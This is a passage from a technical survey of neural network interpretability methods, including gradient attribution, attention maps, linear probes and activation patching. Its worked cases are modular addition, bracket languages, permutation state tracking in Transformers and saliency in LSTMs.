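The other three bits get the same score. For 1011 the output is −1 and every bit gets −0.25, whether the network multiplies bit by bit or in pairs. A third network might count the minus signs, make its output negative if the count is odd, and multiply by the absolute values of the inputs, which are all 1 for actual bits. This network computes the same function, so the scores are again −0.25.

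Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this result. They require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have identical attributions, and they call this implementation invariance. An earlier paper on the method, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), already states the requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which doesn't involve the network's inner workings. Training may also end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which one training reached. That is reasonable if the goal is to assign credit, but the requirement also guarantees that the scores can't show whether a network multiplies in pairs.

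Methods that violate the axiom can detect some of the difference. AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network multiplies the bits one at a time, the last bit gets half the relevance, the third a quarter, and the first two an eighth each. If it multiplies them in pairs, every bit gets a quarter. However, the scores are the same whether the first bit is paired with the second or the third. Inferring anything about the order of multiplication from the scores also requires already knowing that the network multiplies.

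### Networks that agree only on valid inputs

Implementation invariance applies to networks that agree on all inputs, including values like 0.5 that don't stand for any bit. Training on bits doesn't enforce agreement on those values. A more natural counting network adds up its four inputs and looks up the answer for the total, which is 4 if the string has no ones, 2 if it has one, and 0 if it has two. The all-zero baseline also totals 0, so this network outputs +1 there, as it does for a string with two ones, whereas the product of the inputs is 0.

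| Input | Integrated Gradients, product | Integrated Gradients, sum and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1000 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1, −1, −1, −1 |

Both networks classify all 16 strings correctly, but their scores are completely different. So Integrated Gradients can sometimes tell two algorithms apart, but only if their outputs differ on or right next to the path between the baseline and the input.

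Logit gradients can also differ when the output probabilities are the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily, but doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax cancels the addition. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't change either, which is another reason to prefer that difference as the attribution target.

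### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-known case in which researchers used gradients to tell two algorithms apart comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. Many of the networks learned to represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59$$

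Here $k$ is a whole number, and a network typically uses several circles with different values of $k$. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying entries of the two embeddings. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the answer from the line through the centre on which it lies. For this it needs only absolute values, which are easy for a feed-forward block. For a candidate answer $c$, one circle contributes these logits:

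$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With $k=1$ it is 1 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.03 when they differ by 29, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre. A midpoint that close to the centre gives little indication of direction. A network can make up for this with its other circles, where the same two numbers may be closer together.

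The two algorithms should have different gradients. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit. The Clock multiplies the embeddings together, so the logit's gradients with respect to them generally differ. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these two gradients over 100 random combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. It averaged 99.37% for a Transformer whose attention weights were held constant and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention, though both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy.

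This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions. They choose the same answers but have different logits, even on valid inputs. It also helped that Zhong and colleagues had written down both algorithms and knew what gradients to expect from each. They regard the gradient test mainly as a way to rule out the Clock, and rely more on the logits as evidence for the Pizza. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

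Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, deny that these are two different algorithms. They grouped the neurons in the first feed-forward layer by their shared $k$. In both of Zhong and colleagues' published models, each group's inputs depended almost entirely on the sum of the two circle points, as they should in the Pizza algorithm. They also computed the gradient measure for many more networks, using every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The values for the two architectures overlapped, so the measure doesn't always tell them apart. But in their own statistical comparison, they still rate the difference between the architectures on this measure as "very strong", so it is hard to accept their conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics.

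*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network work similarly at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals, such as roughly every fourth number, and together the groups single out one answer. The paper likens this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders, but acknowledges that the networks differ at a lower level. Whether they run one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail an algorithm has to specify.

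### One attention map for two functions

Attention has the same problem. Suppose a head gives each of four bits a weight of 0.25, and each bit's value is the bit itself. The head then outputs the share of ones, $m$, which is 0.75 for 1011. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, start their parity Transformer with a head of this kind because attention weights add up to 1, so they can produce an average but not a count. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) also uses such an average.

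With $r(x)$ for the function that sets negative numbers to zero, a feed-forward block can turn $m$ into either of two outputs:

$$\text{parity} = 4m - 8\,r(m-0.25) + 8\,r(m-0.5) - 8\,r(m-0.75)$$

$$\text{majority} = 4\,r(m-0.5) - 4\,r(m-0.75)$$

The second output, the majority, is 1 if more than half the bits are ones. For 1011, both outputs are 1. For 1000, the parity is 1 and the majority is 0, and for 1111, the parity is 0 and the majority is 1. The attention map is the same in both networks for every string. The value vectors also have the same lengths and directions, so adding those to the map would not distinguish the networks. The networks differ only in the feed-forward block.

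Chiang and Cholak's full design works for strings of any length and made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. However, they set its weights by hand, and the Transformers they trained did not learn parity. The design therefore shows that a Transformer with a uniform map can compute parity, but not that training is likely to produce one that does.

A sharper map narrows the possibilities somewhat. In a network that processes bits in pairs, position 2 might read from position 1 and position 4 from position 3, and one layer later position 4 might read from position 2. If these are the only connections, information about the first bit has to reach position 4 through position 2. But position 2 could be passing on the parity of the first pair, the number of ones in it, or the two bits themselves, and position 4 could compute the right answer from any of these.

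### What a probe finds in each case

In a network that computes parity correctly, a linear probe can decode the answer from the final hidden state, because the network's own output layer does so with a matrix. This is true of all three algorithms, so only probes for intermediate results could distinguish them. A probe for the parity of the first two bits would succeed on both the bit-by-bit and the pairs algorithms, since both compute it. A probe for the parity of the last two bits would be more informative, because only the pairs algorithm requires that value.

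A flexible probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model's state. Chiang and Cholak describe a 1986 feed-forward network by Rumelhart and colleagues that computes parity with one hidden neuron per bit. The first neuron switches on if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output layer adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For 1011, the first three neurons are on, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A probe with four hidden neurons can therefore decode parity from a state that stores only the four bits.

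A linear probe can't do this, just as it couldn't decode whether two entries were equal in the earlier example. But it can decode the number of ones perfectly, because that number is the sum of the bits. If a network gathers all four bits at one position and then multiplies them in pairs, a linear probe will find the count there, even though the network never uses it. The residual stream makes this more likely because it keeps the original bits available.

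Several accounts can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the parity of two bits. They tried every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the network's neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed parity perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the recorded activations, and found 535.8 on average.

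Most of these interpretations were incompatible with each other. The network had more neurons than the task required, which probably contributed to the ambiguity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid interpretations fell as the number of gates increased, but only up to four gates.

### Bracket languages

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in a task closer to real text. The task uses a bracket language, also called a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs may be nested but must not cross. For example, [()] is valid but ([)] is not. The standard way to process such strings is with a stack. A program adds each opening bracket to this list and removes the most recent one when its partner arrives. The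 last bracket on the list determines which closing bracket may come next.

Earlier work described attention heads that seem to work like a stack, because they read from the last bracket that is still open. Wen and colleagues call the attention maps of these heads stack-like, and asked whether a Transformer needs them.

Their main theorem covers two-layer Transformers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and its depth, the number of brackets open at that point. If such a network predicts perfectly at every length, its second layer must satisfy what they call the balance condition, which requires the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to cancel. They must cancel because inserting any number of complete pairs into a string doesn't change which bracket has to be closed next. If each pair left even a small remainder,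 enough pairs would drown out the information about the brackets still open.

For the two contributions to cancel every time, the ratio between the attention weights on the two brackets must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. For example, if the opening bracket always gets three times as much weight as its partner, the partner's value vector can point in the opposite direction and be three times as long. The condition doesn't restrict how a head divides its attention among pairs, so very different attention maps can satisfy it. It is necessary as long as every bracket contributes something to the layer's output. Wen and colleagues also proved that it is sufficient when the first layer is suitable and the feed-forward network after the second layer's attention is large enough.

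Uniform attention satisfies the condition with a ratio of 1. In the string [(), the vectors for the two round brackets cancel and only the square bracket remains, so the feed-forward network can identify the next closing bracket as square. If several brackets are still open, their depths show which one to close first. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length, and the models they trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate. A uniform attention map is the same for every string of a given length, and it looks just like the map of the head that computes the share of ones.

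To find out what ordinary training produces, the researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two types of brackets and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention maps were not stack-like. For each setup, the researchers trained models from 40 random initialisations and compared the second-layer attention maps on the same string of 16 brackets. The table gives the average sum of squared differences between corresponding cells of two maps.

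| Maps compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position information | 2.27 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |
| Trained models with a first layer limited to type and depth | 0.24 |

In the ordinary models, two maps from different initialisations differ almost as much as two random maps do. The restricted model in the last row is an exception. The theorem allows many different maps for exactly this kind of model, but training from different initialisations produced nearly the same one. Wen and colleagues suspect that the restriction strongly limits which solutions training finds. Even in this model, changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encodes type and depth led to visibly different maps.

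The balance condition was more useful than the maps for predicting how accurate a model would be. Wen and colleagues tested restricted models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. The models that violated the condition more were less accurate. They also trained models with a penalty for changing their predictions when complete pairs of brackets were added to the start of a string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. An attention map can't show these violations because they also depend on the value vectors.

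Looking at weights in isolation is no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some of the weights in a large, random Transformer to zero can make it approximate either of two smaller Transformers with different functions. With high probability, one can do this so that any one chosen weight matrix is identical in both versions, which makes it impossible to tell them apart from that matrix alone.

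An attention map that looks meaningful can also be irrelevant to how the model does its task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. In one layer, the head attended to closing brackets, which doesn't help copy a string that also contains opening ones. The model could copy without attention because the residual connection carries each token through the layers.

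The paper's title overstates its results, though Wen and colleagues are careful about this in the text. They criticise "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time, and say their results don't contradict work that traces a whole circuit in a particular model. The theorems show that uninformative solutions exist, not how often training produces them, and the experiments use small models and an artificial language. Interpretable attention maps can still emerge, and other researchers have found many in larger models trained on natural language. Wen and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether heads with interpretable maps matter more than others. When researchers disable one head at a time, the most important heads are often not the interpretable ones. But when they remove many heads and let the rest adapt, most of the remaining heads have a recognisable function.

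## A worked case: how language models track a changing state

Researchers can learn more by combining probes, attention maps and interventions than by using each separately, provided they first work out what results each competing algorithm would produce under each method. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for Transformers that track a few objects as a series of actions rearranges them.

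### Composing permutations

The task starts with three or five objects in a fixed order. The model reads 100 actions, each a single token that stands for one way of rearranging the objects, and after every action it has to output the current order. With three objects, a sequence might begin like this:

| Action | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | A C B |
| Move the last object to the front | B A C |
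| Swap positions 1 and 2 | A B C |

Such a rearrangement is a permutation. Three objects have 6 permutations, and five have 120. We write $a_1a_2$ for the permutation produced by carrying out $a_1$ and then $a_2$, so the state after $t$ actions is $s_t = a_1a_2\cdots a_t$. The order of the actions matters. The first two actions in the table lead to B A C, but in reverse order they lead to C B A.

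The task is less artificial than it looks. Barrington proved in the 1980s that many other problems, such as evaluating a logical formula, can be converted into composing permutations of five objects.

The state's parity is much easier to compute than its other properties. Any permutation is a series of swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same however the swaps are chosen. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, so that action is even. The state is odd if an odd number of the actions so far were odd, regardless of order. A network can therefore find the parity by counting the odd actions, as with strings of bits, and knowing the parity rules out half the possible states.

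Li and colleagues generated a million sequences and used 90% of them for training. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text.

### Four candidate algorithms

The sequential algorithm adds one action per layer. Layer 1 computes $a_1a_2$ at position 2, layer 2 uses that result to compute $a_1a_2a_3$ at position 3, and so on. The state after eight actions is ready at layer 7, and a 12-layer model could track at most 13 actions this way.

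The associative algorithm exploits the fact that the grouping of the actions doesn't matter, since $(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$ is the same permutation as $((a_1a_2)a_3)a_4$. With eight actions, the last position gets its answer in three layers:

1. In layer 1, position 8 reads from position 7 and computes $a_7a_8$. Every other position likewise combines its action with the one before it.
2. In layer 2, position 8 reads from position 6, which now holds $a_5a_6$, and computes $a_5a_6a_7a_8$.
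3. In layer 3, position 8 reads from position 4, which now holds $a_1a_2a_3a_4$, and computes the product of all eight actions.

If $h_t^{\ell}$ stands for the permutation that the hidden state at position $t$ encodes after layer $\ell$, the rule is

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1}}^{\ell-1}\; h_t^{\ell-1}$$

A position that already covers everything back to the first action keeps its result. The number of actions covered doubles with each layer, so 100 actions need seven layers. This is the block-wise shortcut that Liu and colleagues had shown to be possible. After layer 2, position 8 holds the product $a_5a_6a_7a_8$, which describes what the last four actions do to the objects, whatever order they were in before. It doesn't hold an order that the objects were actually in until layer 3.

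The parallel algorithm needs the same small number of layers for a sequence of any length. With three objects, every permutation is a rotation, possibly combined with a swap. Each swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count, so the algorithm only needs to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and keep a running count of rotations modulo 3. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for five objects, so Li and colleagues consider this algorithm only for three.

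In the parity-associative algorithm, the network first computes the parity by counting in a few early layers, then works out the rest of the state by combining longer and longer stretches of the input. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal of this kind. They deliberately leave open how the network combines two stretches once it has split off the parity.

### What each algorithm predicts

Li and colleagues trained two linear probes for each layer, one to decode the state $s_t$ from the hidden state at position $t$ and one to decode only its parity. The number of positions with a decodable state should grow by one per layer under the sequential algorithm and double per layer under the associative algorithm.

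Their main intervention was prefix patching, a form of activation patching that replaces many hidden states at once. It uses two sequences that differ only in the first action and therefore end in different states. The experimenter runs the network on the second sequence, the corrupted one, but after layer $\ell$ replaces the hidden states at positions 1 to $k$ with those from the first sequence, the clean one. Li and colleagues measured how far the final answer shifts towards the clean one with the normalised logit difference:

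$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \mathrm{LD} = \log p(\hat y) - \log p(\hat y')$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's answer to the clean sequence and $\hat y'$ its answer to the corrupted one. If LD is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 4 in the patched run, the NLD is 12/16, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

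A patch works only if it includes the position that passes on information about the first action. In the associative algorithm with eight actions, this is position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2, and position 8, the last position, after layer 3.

| After layer | Position 8 holds (associative) | Associative | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_8$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $a_7a_8$ | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | $a_5a_6a_7a_8$ | 4 | 3 |
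| 3 | $a_1a_2\cdots a_8$ | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | $a_1a_2\cdots a_8$ | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns give both the number of positions whose state a probe should decode and the length of the shortest prefix that restores the clean answer. The two predictions are the same for these algorithms but can differ for others. A network might pass the actions along as a list without composing them. Patching would then give the associative pattern, but a linear probe couldn't reliably decode the product from the list. Another network might compute all the states but never use them. The probe would then succeed and the patch would fail.

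The parallel algorithm predicts a sudden change from the first few layers, where a short prefix is enough, to later layers, where the whole sequence is needed. The probes should likewise go from failing to succeeding completely within a fixed number of layers.

For the parity-associative algorithm, the state probe should behave as in the associative one, but parity should be decodable everywhere from an early layer on. The patching result should depend on whether the first actions of the two sequences have the same parity. If they do, the final states also have the same parity, and patching should produce the same pattern as in the associative algorithm. If they don't, the last position will encode the corrupted parity after a few layers, and patching earlier positions in later layers can't correct it. The patched network then combines the parity of one state with the rest of the other. Li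 and colleagues expected patches in this region to have about half the full effect when averaged over both kinds of pair.

### Two types of trained model

Some of the trained models matched the predictions of the associative algorithm, and the others matched those of the parity-associative algorithm. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different types of model. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the sequential or the parallel algorithm.

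| Test | Associative type | Parity-associative type |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the state | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | Same |
| Probe for parity | Fails at every layer, or succeeds only at the last | Succeeds from early layers on |
| Prefix patching, same parity | Necessary prefix grows exponentially | Same |
| Prefix patching, opposite parity | Same as for equal parity | Only the whole sequence fully restores the answer after the early layers |
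| Highest parity-head score, three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity-head score, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |
| Length at which accuracy falls below 98% | Same for state and parity | Greater for parity than for state |

In the parity-associative models for three objects, parity became decodable at around layer 2. The state probe there gave the right order a probability of about a third, as expected if the parity is known and three orders remain. Patching located the parity computation slightly later, at around layers 3 to 5. As predicted, patching at the intermediate layers led specifically to answers with the wrong parity.

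The parity-head score is the share of sequence lengths at which a head attends significantly more to odd actions than to even ones. Attending to odd actions is a sensible first step in counting them, but the attention map alone would only have suggested that the model counts them.

A linear probe can decode the state of an associative model but not the parity, even though the state determines the parity. This would happen if the six states were the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd states alternating. A linear probe could single out each corner, but no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones. In the parity-associative models, the six states formed a triangular prism, with the even states in one triangle and the odd ones in the other, so a plane can separate them.

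The probing and patching results were stable within a single model. Li and colleagues trained ten probes of each kind on different subsets of the data, and the standard deviation of the probes' accuracy was below 0.1 percentage points. The patching results also varied little across 200 pairs of sequences.

Deleting hidden states gave further support. In the eight-action example, position 8 uses nothing more from positions 5 to 7 after layer 2, so setting them to zero from then on should do no harm. Under the sequential algorithm, position 7 remains necessary until the last step. In both types of model, Li and colleagues could delete a stretch before the last position that grew exponentially with depth. Deleting any single position in the early layers did great damage, while in later layers the important positions were increasingly far apart.

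### What the combination could establish

No single test in the table both identifies the type of model and shows how it works. The state probe gives the same result for both types. The parity probe tells them apart, but its failure in the associative type is weak evidence by itself, because the probe is linear. Patching with pairs of opposite parity doesn't have this limitation, and it independently shows that the associative models have no early stage at which the parity is fixed and the rest of the state is not. Behaviour on longer sequences divides the models in the same way and can be measured without access to hidden states. Probing and patching identified the same models as associative.

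This agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between attention weights and gradients was in the dispute over attention. Li and colleagues wrote down the algorithms and their predictions, and the results from each method could have contradicted the others. In the earlier dispute, nobody had derived what either method should show if a given account of the model were true.

They did not include gradient attribution, and scores for the input actions would probably have added little. Replacing any one action with a different one always changes the final order of the objects, so every action is necessary under all four algorithms, and there is no basis for ranking the actions by importance.

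Li and colleagues call the predicted signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. The absence of a signature rules out its algorithm, but a different algorithm could produce the same signature. They probed for the state and its parity, but not for products such as $a_5a_6a_7a_8$ at position 8, which are the associative algorithm's most distinctive prediction. The deletion results show that the necessary information from the most recent actions has reached the last position by a certain layer, but not that it is stored there as a single permutation. A network that combined three stretches in some layers and two in others would also produce an exponential curve.

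The attention patterns of the associative models are only loosely consistent with the algorithm. Li and colleagues kept only connections that had a weight above 0.95 and were among the strongest for both positions they linked. The remaining connections looked like a tree that reaches further back at each layer, but they still included redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because several trees overlap. There is much stronger evidence that the models don't process one action per layer, especially since a 12-layer model can track 100 actions.

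### Which type a model becomes

A model's type can be seen early in training. Associative models get better at tracking the state and its parity together, whereas parity-associative models learn to track parity over all 100 actions before they learn to track the state. Li and colleagues therefore classified most models by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the probes and patches. Their counts of how often each type occurs depend on that shortcut.

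By this measure, model size made little difference. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the types. Pythia models tended to become associative if they had been pretrained on text, and parity-associative if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also influence which type a model became by changing what it was trained on first. Training on parity first made a model parity-associative, even if it was a pretrained Pythia. Training a randomly initialised model first on artificial documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together always made it associative, while documents of random permutations had no such effect.

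Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, repeated parts of the study and got less consistent results. Of three Pythia-160M models they trained from random weights on three objects, one learned parity first and two were associative. In a later set of eight, seven learned parity first, which fits the original tendency better. With five objects and much narrower models, they compared 36 pairs of random seeds at each of three depths. Between 28 and 33 models per depth learned parity first, and none became associative.

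They also trained models of different depths on three objects and recorded the first position at which accuracy fell below 98%. After 10,000 steps, the median position was 6.5 with three layers, 9 with four, 15 with seven and 39 with twelve. The sequential algorithm, which handles one action per layer, could manage only 4, 5, 8 and 13 actions, so these models did better. But an ideal associative model would manage all 100 actions with seven layers, so the associative algorithm is at best an approximate description of what these networks had learned by then.

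### Why parity in particular

Zhang and Li's main result is that parity is one of a wider class of shortcuts. They trained four-layer Transformers on many sets of actions. Most tracked the exact state for a short stretch, then only identified a group of possible states and guessed among them. With three objects, the parity leaves three possible orders, and accuracy at later positions was 33.3%. With four objects, it leaves twelve, and accuracy was 8.3%.

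Parity is useless if all the actions are even, because then the state is always even too. Models trained on the 12 even permutations of four objects still found a shortcut. They sorted the states into three classes of four, and chose the right class 99.97% of the time and the right state 25.0% of the time. Zhang and Li proved that the class is exactly what a network can work out with certainty from the actions if it ignores their order. With all permutations of three, four or five objects, such a network can work out only the parity. With the 60 even permutations of five objects it can work out nothing, and the models did no better than chance, at about 1.7%.

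Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier actions to check that the models ignored order. Across 28 training runs, shuffling barely changed the predictions beyond the stretch that a model tracked exactly. This result helps explain why a network would learn parity first, but Zhang and Li do not explain why training settles there.

A linear probe also missed a yes-or-no property that the model had learned. It decoded the property with only 51% accuracy, because the model represented it as the product of two other properties, each of which a linear probe could read.

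### From permutations to sentences

Li and colleagues also wrote the three-object task in natural language, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3". A pretrained Pythia model again showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, and one trained from random weights looked closer to the associative algorithm. This is the reverse of the tendency with single-token actions. The reversal may be due to chance, since there was only one model of each kind.

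Models not trained on permutations seem to work differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, continues with instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Like Li and colleagues, they set out rival hypotheses and what probes should find under each.

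If CodeLlama-13B kept a running record of all the boxes, probes at the last word should be able to tell which box each object is in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). Probes for whether an object is in the box that the question asks about reached nearly 90% (chance is about 50%). The box's earlier contents were not decodable in earlier layers than its final contents, as they should have been if the model worked through the changes to that box layer by layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel, once the question has named a box.

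They suspect that the contrast with the permutation models arises because their texts name the objects. This is plausible because, to locate the apple, a model only needs the last instruction that mentions it, whereas in the permutation task the effect of each action on an object depends on where all the earlier actions have left it.

The probes are again linear, but Tang and colleagues also patched attention heads to trace which ones were involved. They found that when an object is removed from a box, the model attaches a tag to the object. The tag suppresses the object as an answer in general, not just for that box. From this they predicted mistakes that existing tests had not covered, and the model made them.

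## Following information across recurrent steps and generated tokens

The Transformers in the permutation study computed every state in a single pass through their layers. A recurrent network instead updates one state at each input, and a language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token. In both, an early input can affect the output through a long chain of intermediate steps, and gradients, attention maps and probes can all miss that effect.

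### Why early inputs get small gradients

A recurrent network computes $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and makes its prediction $S$ from the last state, $h_T$. The input $x_t$ can affect $S$ only by changing $h_t$, which changes $h_{t+1}$, and so on to the end. By the chain rule, the gradient therefore contains one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; D_T\, D_{T-1} \cdots D_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

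If the state is a single number and every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.35 ten steps before the end and 0.00003 a hundred steps before it. Factors above 1 would make the product grow.

Researchers designed the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, to reduce this problem. It has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates with gates between 0 and 1:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

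Here $\tilde c_t$ is the new content, $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old content stays. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Along the direct path through the cell state, the gradient is multiplied by the forget gate at each step. A gate of 0.95 leaves about 8% of the gradient after 50 steps, while a gate of 1 leaves all of it.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the gradient vanishes in LSTMs too. Their approximation of the gradient multiplies the forget gate by two other factors at every step. This probably overstates the decay, because those factors convert the cell state into the hidden state, which happens only once on the direct path. But their experiments do show the gradient vanishing in LSTMs.

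In one experiment, LSTMs were trained on 100-step sequences of random noise. In one block of each sequence, some features were raised by 1 for one class and lowered by 1 for the other, so the gradient map should highlight that block. The map is scored by its overlap with the absolute values of the input. Because the input contains noise everywhere, even a map that highlighted only the block would score well below 1.

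| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Map score, LSTM | Map score, modified LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Last 30 steps | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

In the first row, the LSTM was barely better than guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the block. The map was therefore right not to highlight the block, and this result is no evidence against gradients. In the second row, the network classified almost every sequence correctly from a block that ended 30 steps before the prediction, but the map did not highlight any of the block.

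At each step, the modified LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short path to every input. It is a different network, so its map doesn't automatically explain the original, but a test on brain scans suggests that the map can still help. People performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and the networks had to identify the task. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the top tenth of features in the ordinary LSTM's map came from that period. Removing those top features lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top features in the modified network's map lowered it by 6%, so the ordinary LSTM was relying on inputs that its own map had not ranked highly.

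### Tests on LSTMs built by hand

When an attribution map of a trained network looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the method is bad or the network is strange. Hao (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that their algorithms were known.

In one task, a network must detect whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with any number of letters between the two in the pair. The string acb qualifies because a comes before b. Hao built two networks that both classify every string correctly. One uses counters for the letters seen so far and for the letters that complete a pair. The other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. At each step, this network overwrites its cell state with a code for the automaton's new state and the latest letter.

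To test a method, Hao removed the letter with the highest score, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no pair was left. The table shows the average share of letters removed from 100 random strings, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a letter with zeros | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
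| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated Gradients performed close to the best possible on the counter network but close to random on the automaton network. On the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP gave a score only to the last letter.

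Replacing a letter with zeros was the only method that did much better than random on both networks. Much of its success on the automaton network arises because an all-zero input resets that network to its starting state. A letter therefore gets a score exactly when the letters after it, on their own, would be classified differently from the full string. The scores correctly describe how the network responds to an input that never occurs in the task, and the resulting order happens to be useful.

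Some of the other failures come from details of the calculation. In a network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, the plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero because Hao added two equal and opposite derivatives. Adding their absolute values would have avoided this. LRP gave zero to any opening stretch with equally many a's and b's, since the counter was then back at zero and LRP had nothing to distribute. When Hao made the gates less extreme, this happened in only 0.2% of strings, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%.

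Trained networks usually have less extreme gates than these, so gradients may work better on them. But as Hao points out, the user of a trained network doesn't know which kind of algorithm it runs, so they can't tell whether the chosen method suits it.

### Recovering the rule that updates the state

An explanation of a recurrent network has to describe how the network updates its hidden state from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes this update for networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

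They first looked for fixed points, states that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives no input. They found about 500, which lay close to a single curve. When they started the network from states it had visited on real reviews and gave it no input, its state stopped changing within a few steps. A curve of fixed points like this is called a line attractor. It can store a quantity, here the evidence so far, because the state stays where the last input left it. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

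Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update. With $\Delta h$ for the distance from the fixed point,

$$\Delta h_t = J_{\mathrm{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\mathrm{inp}}\,x_t$$

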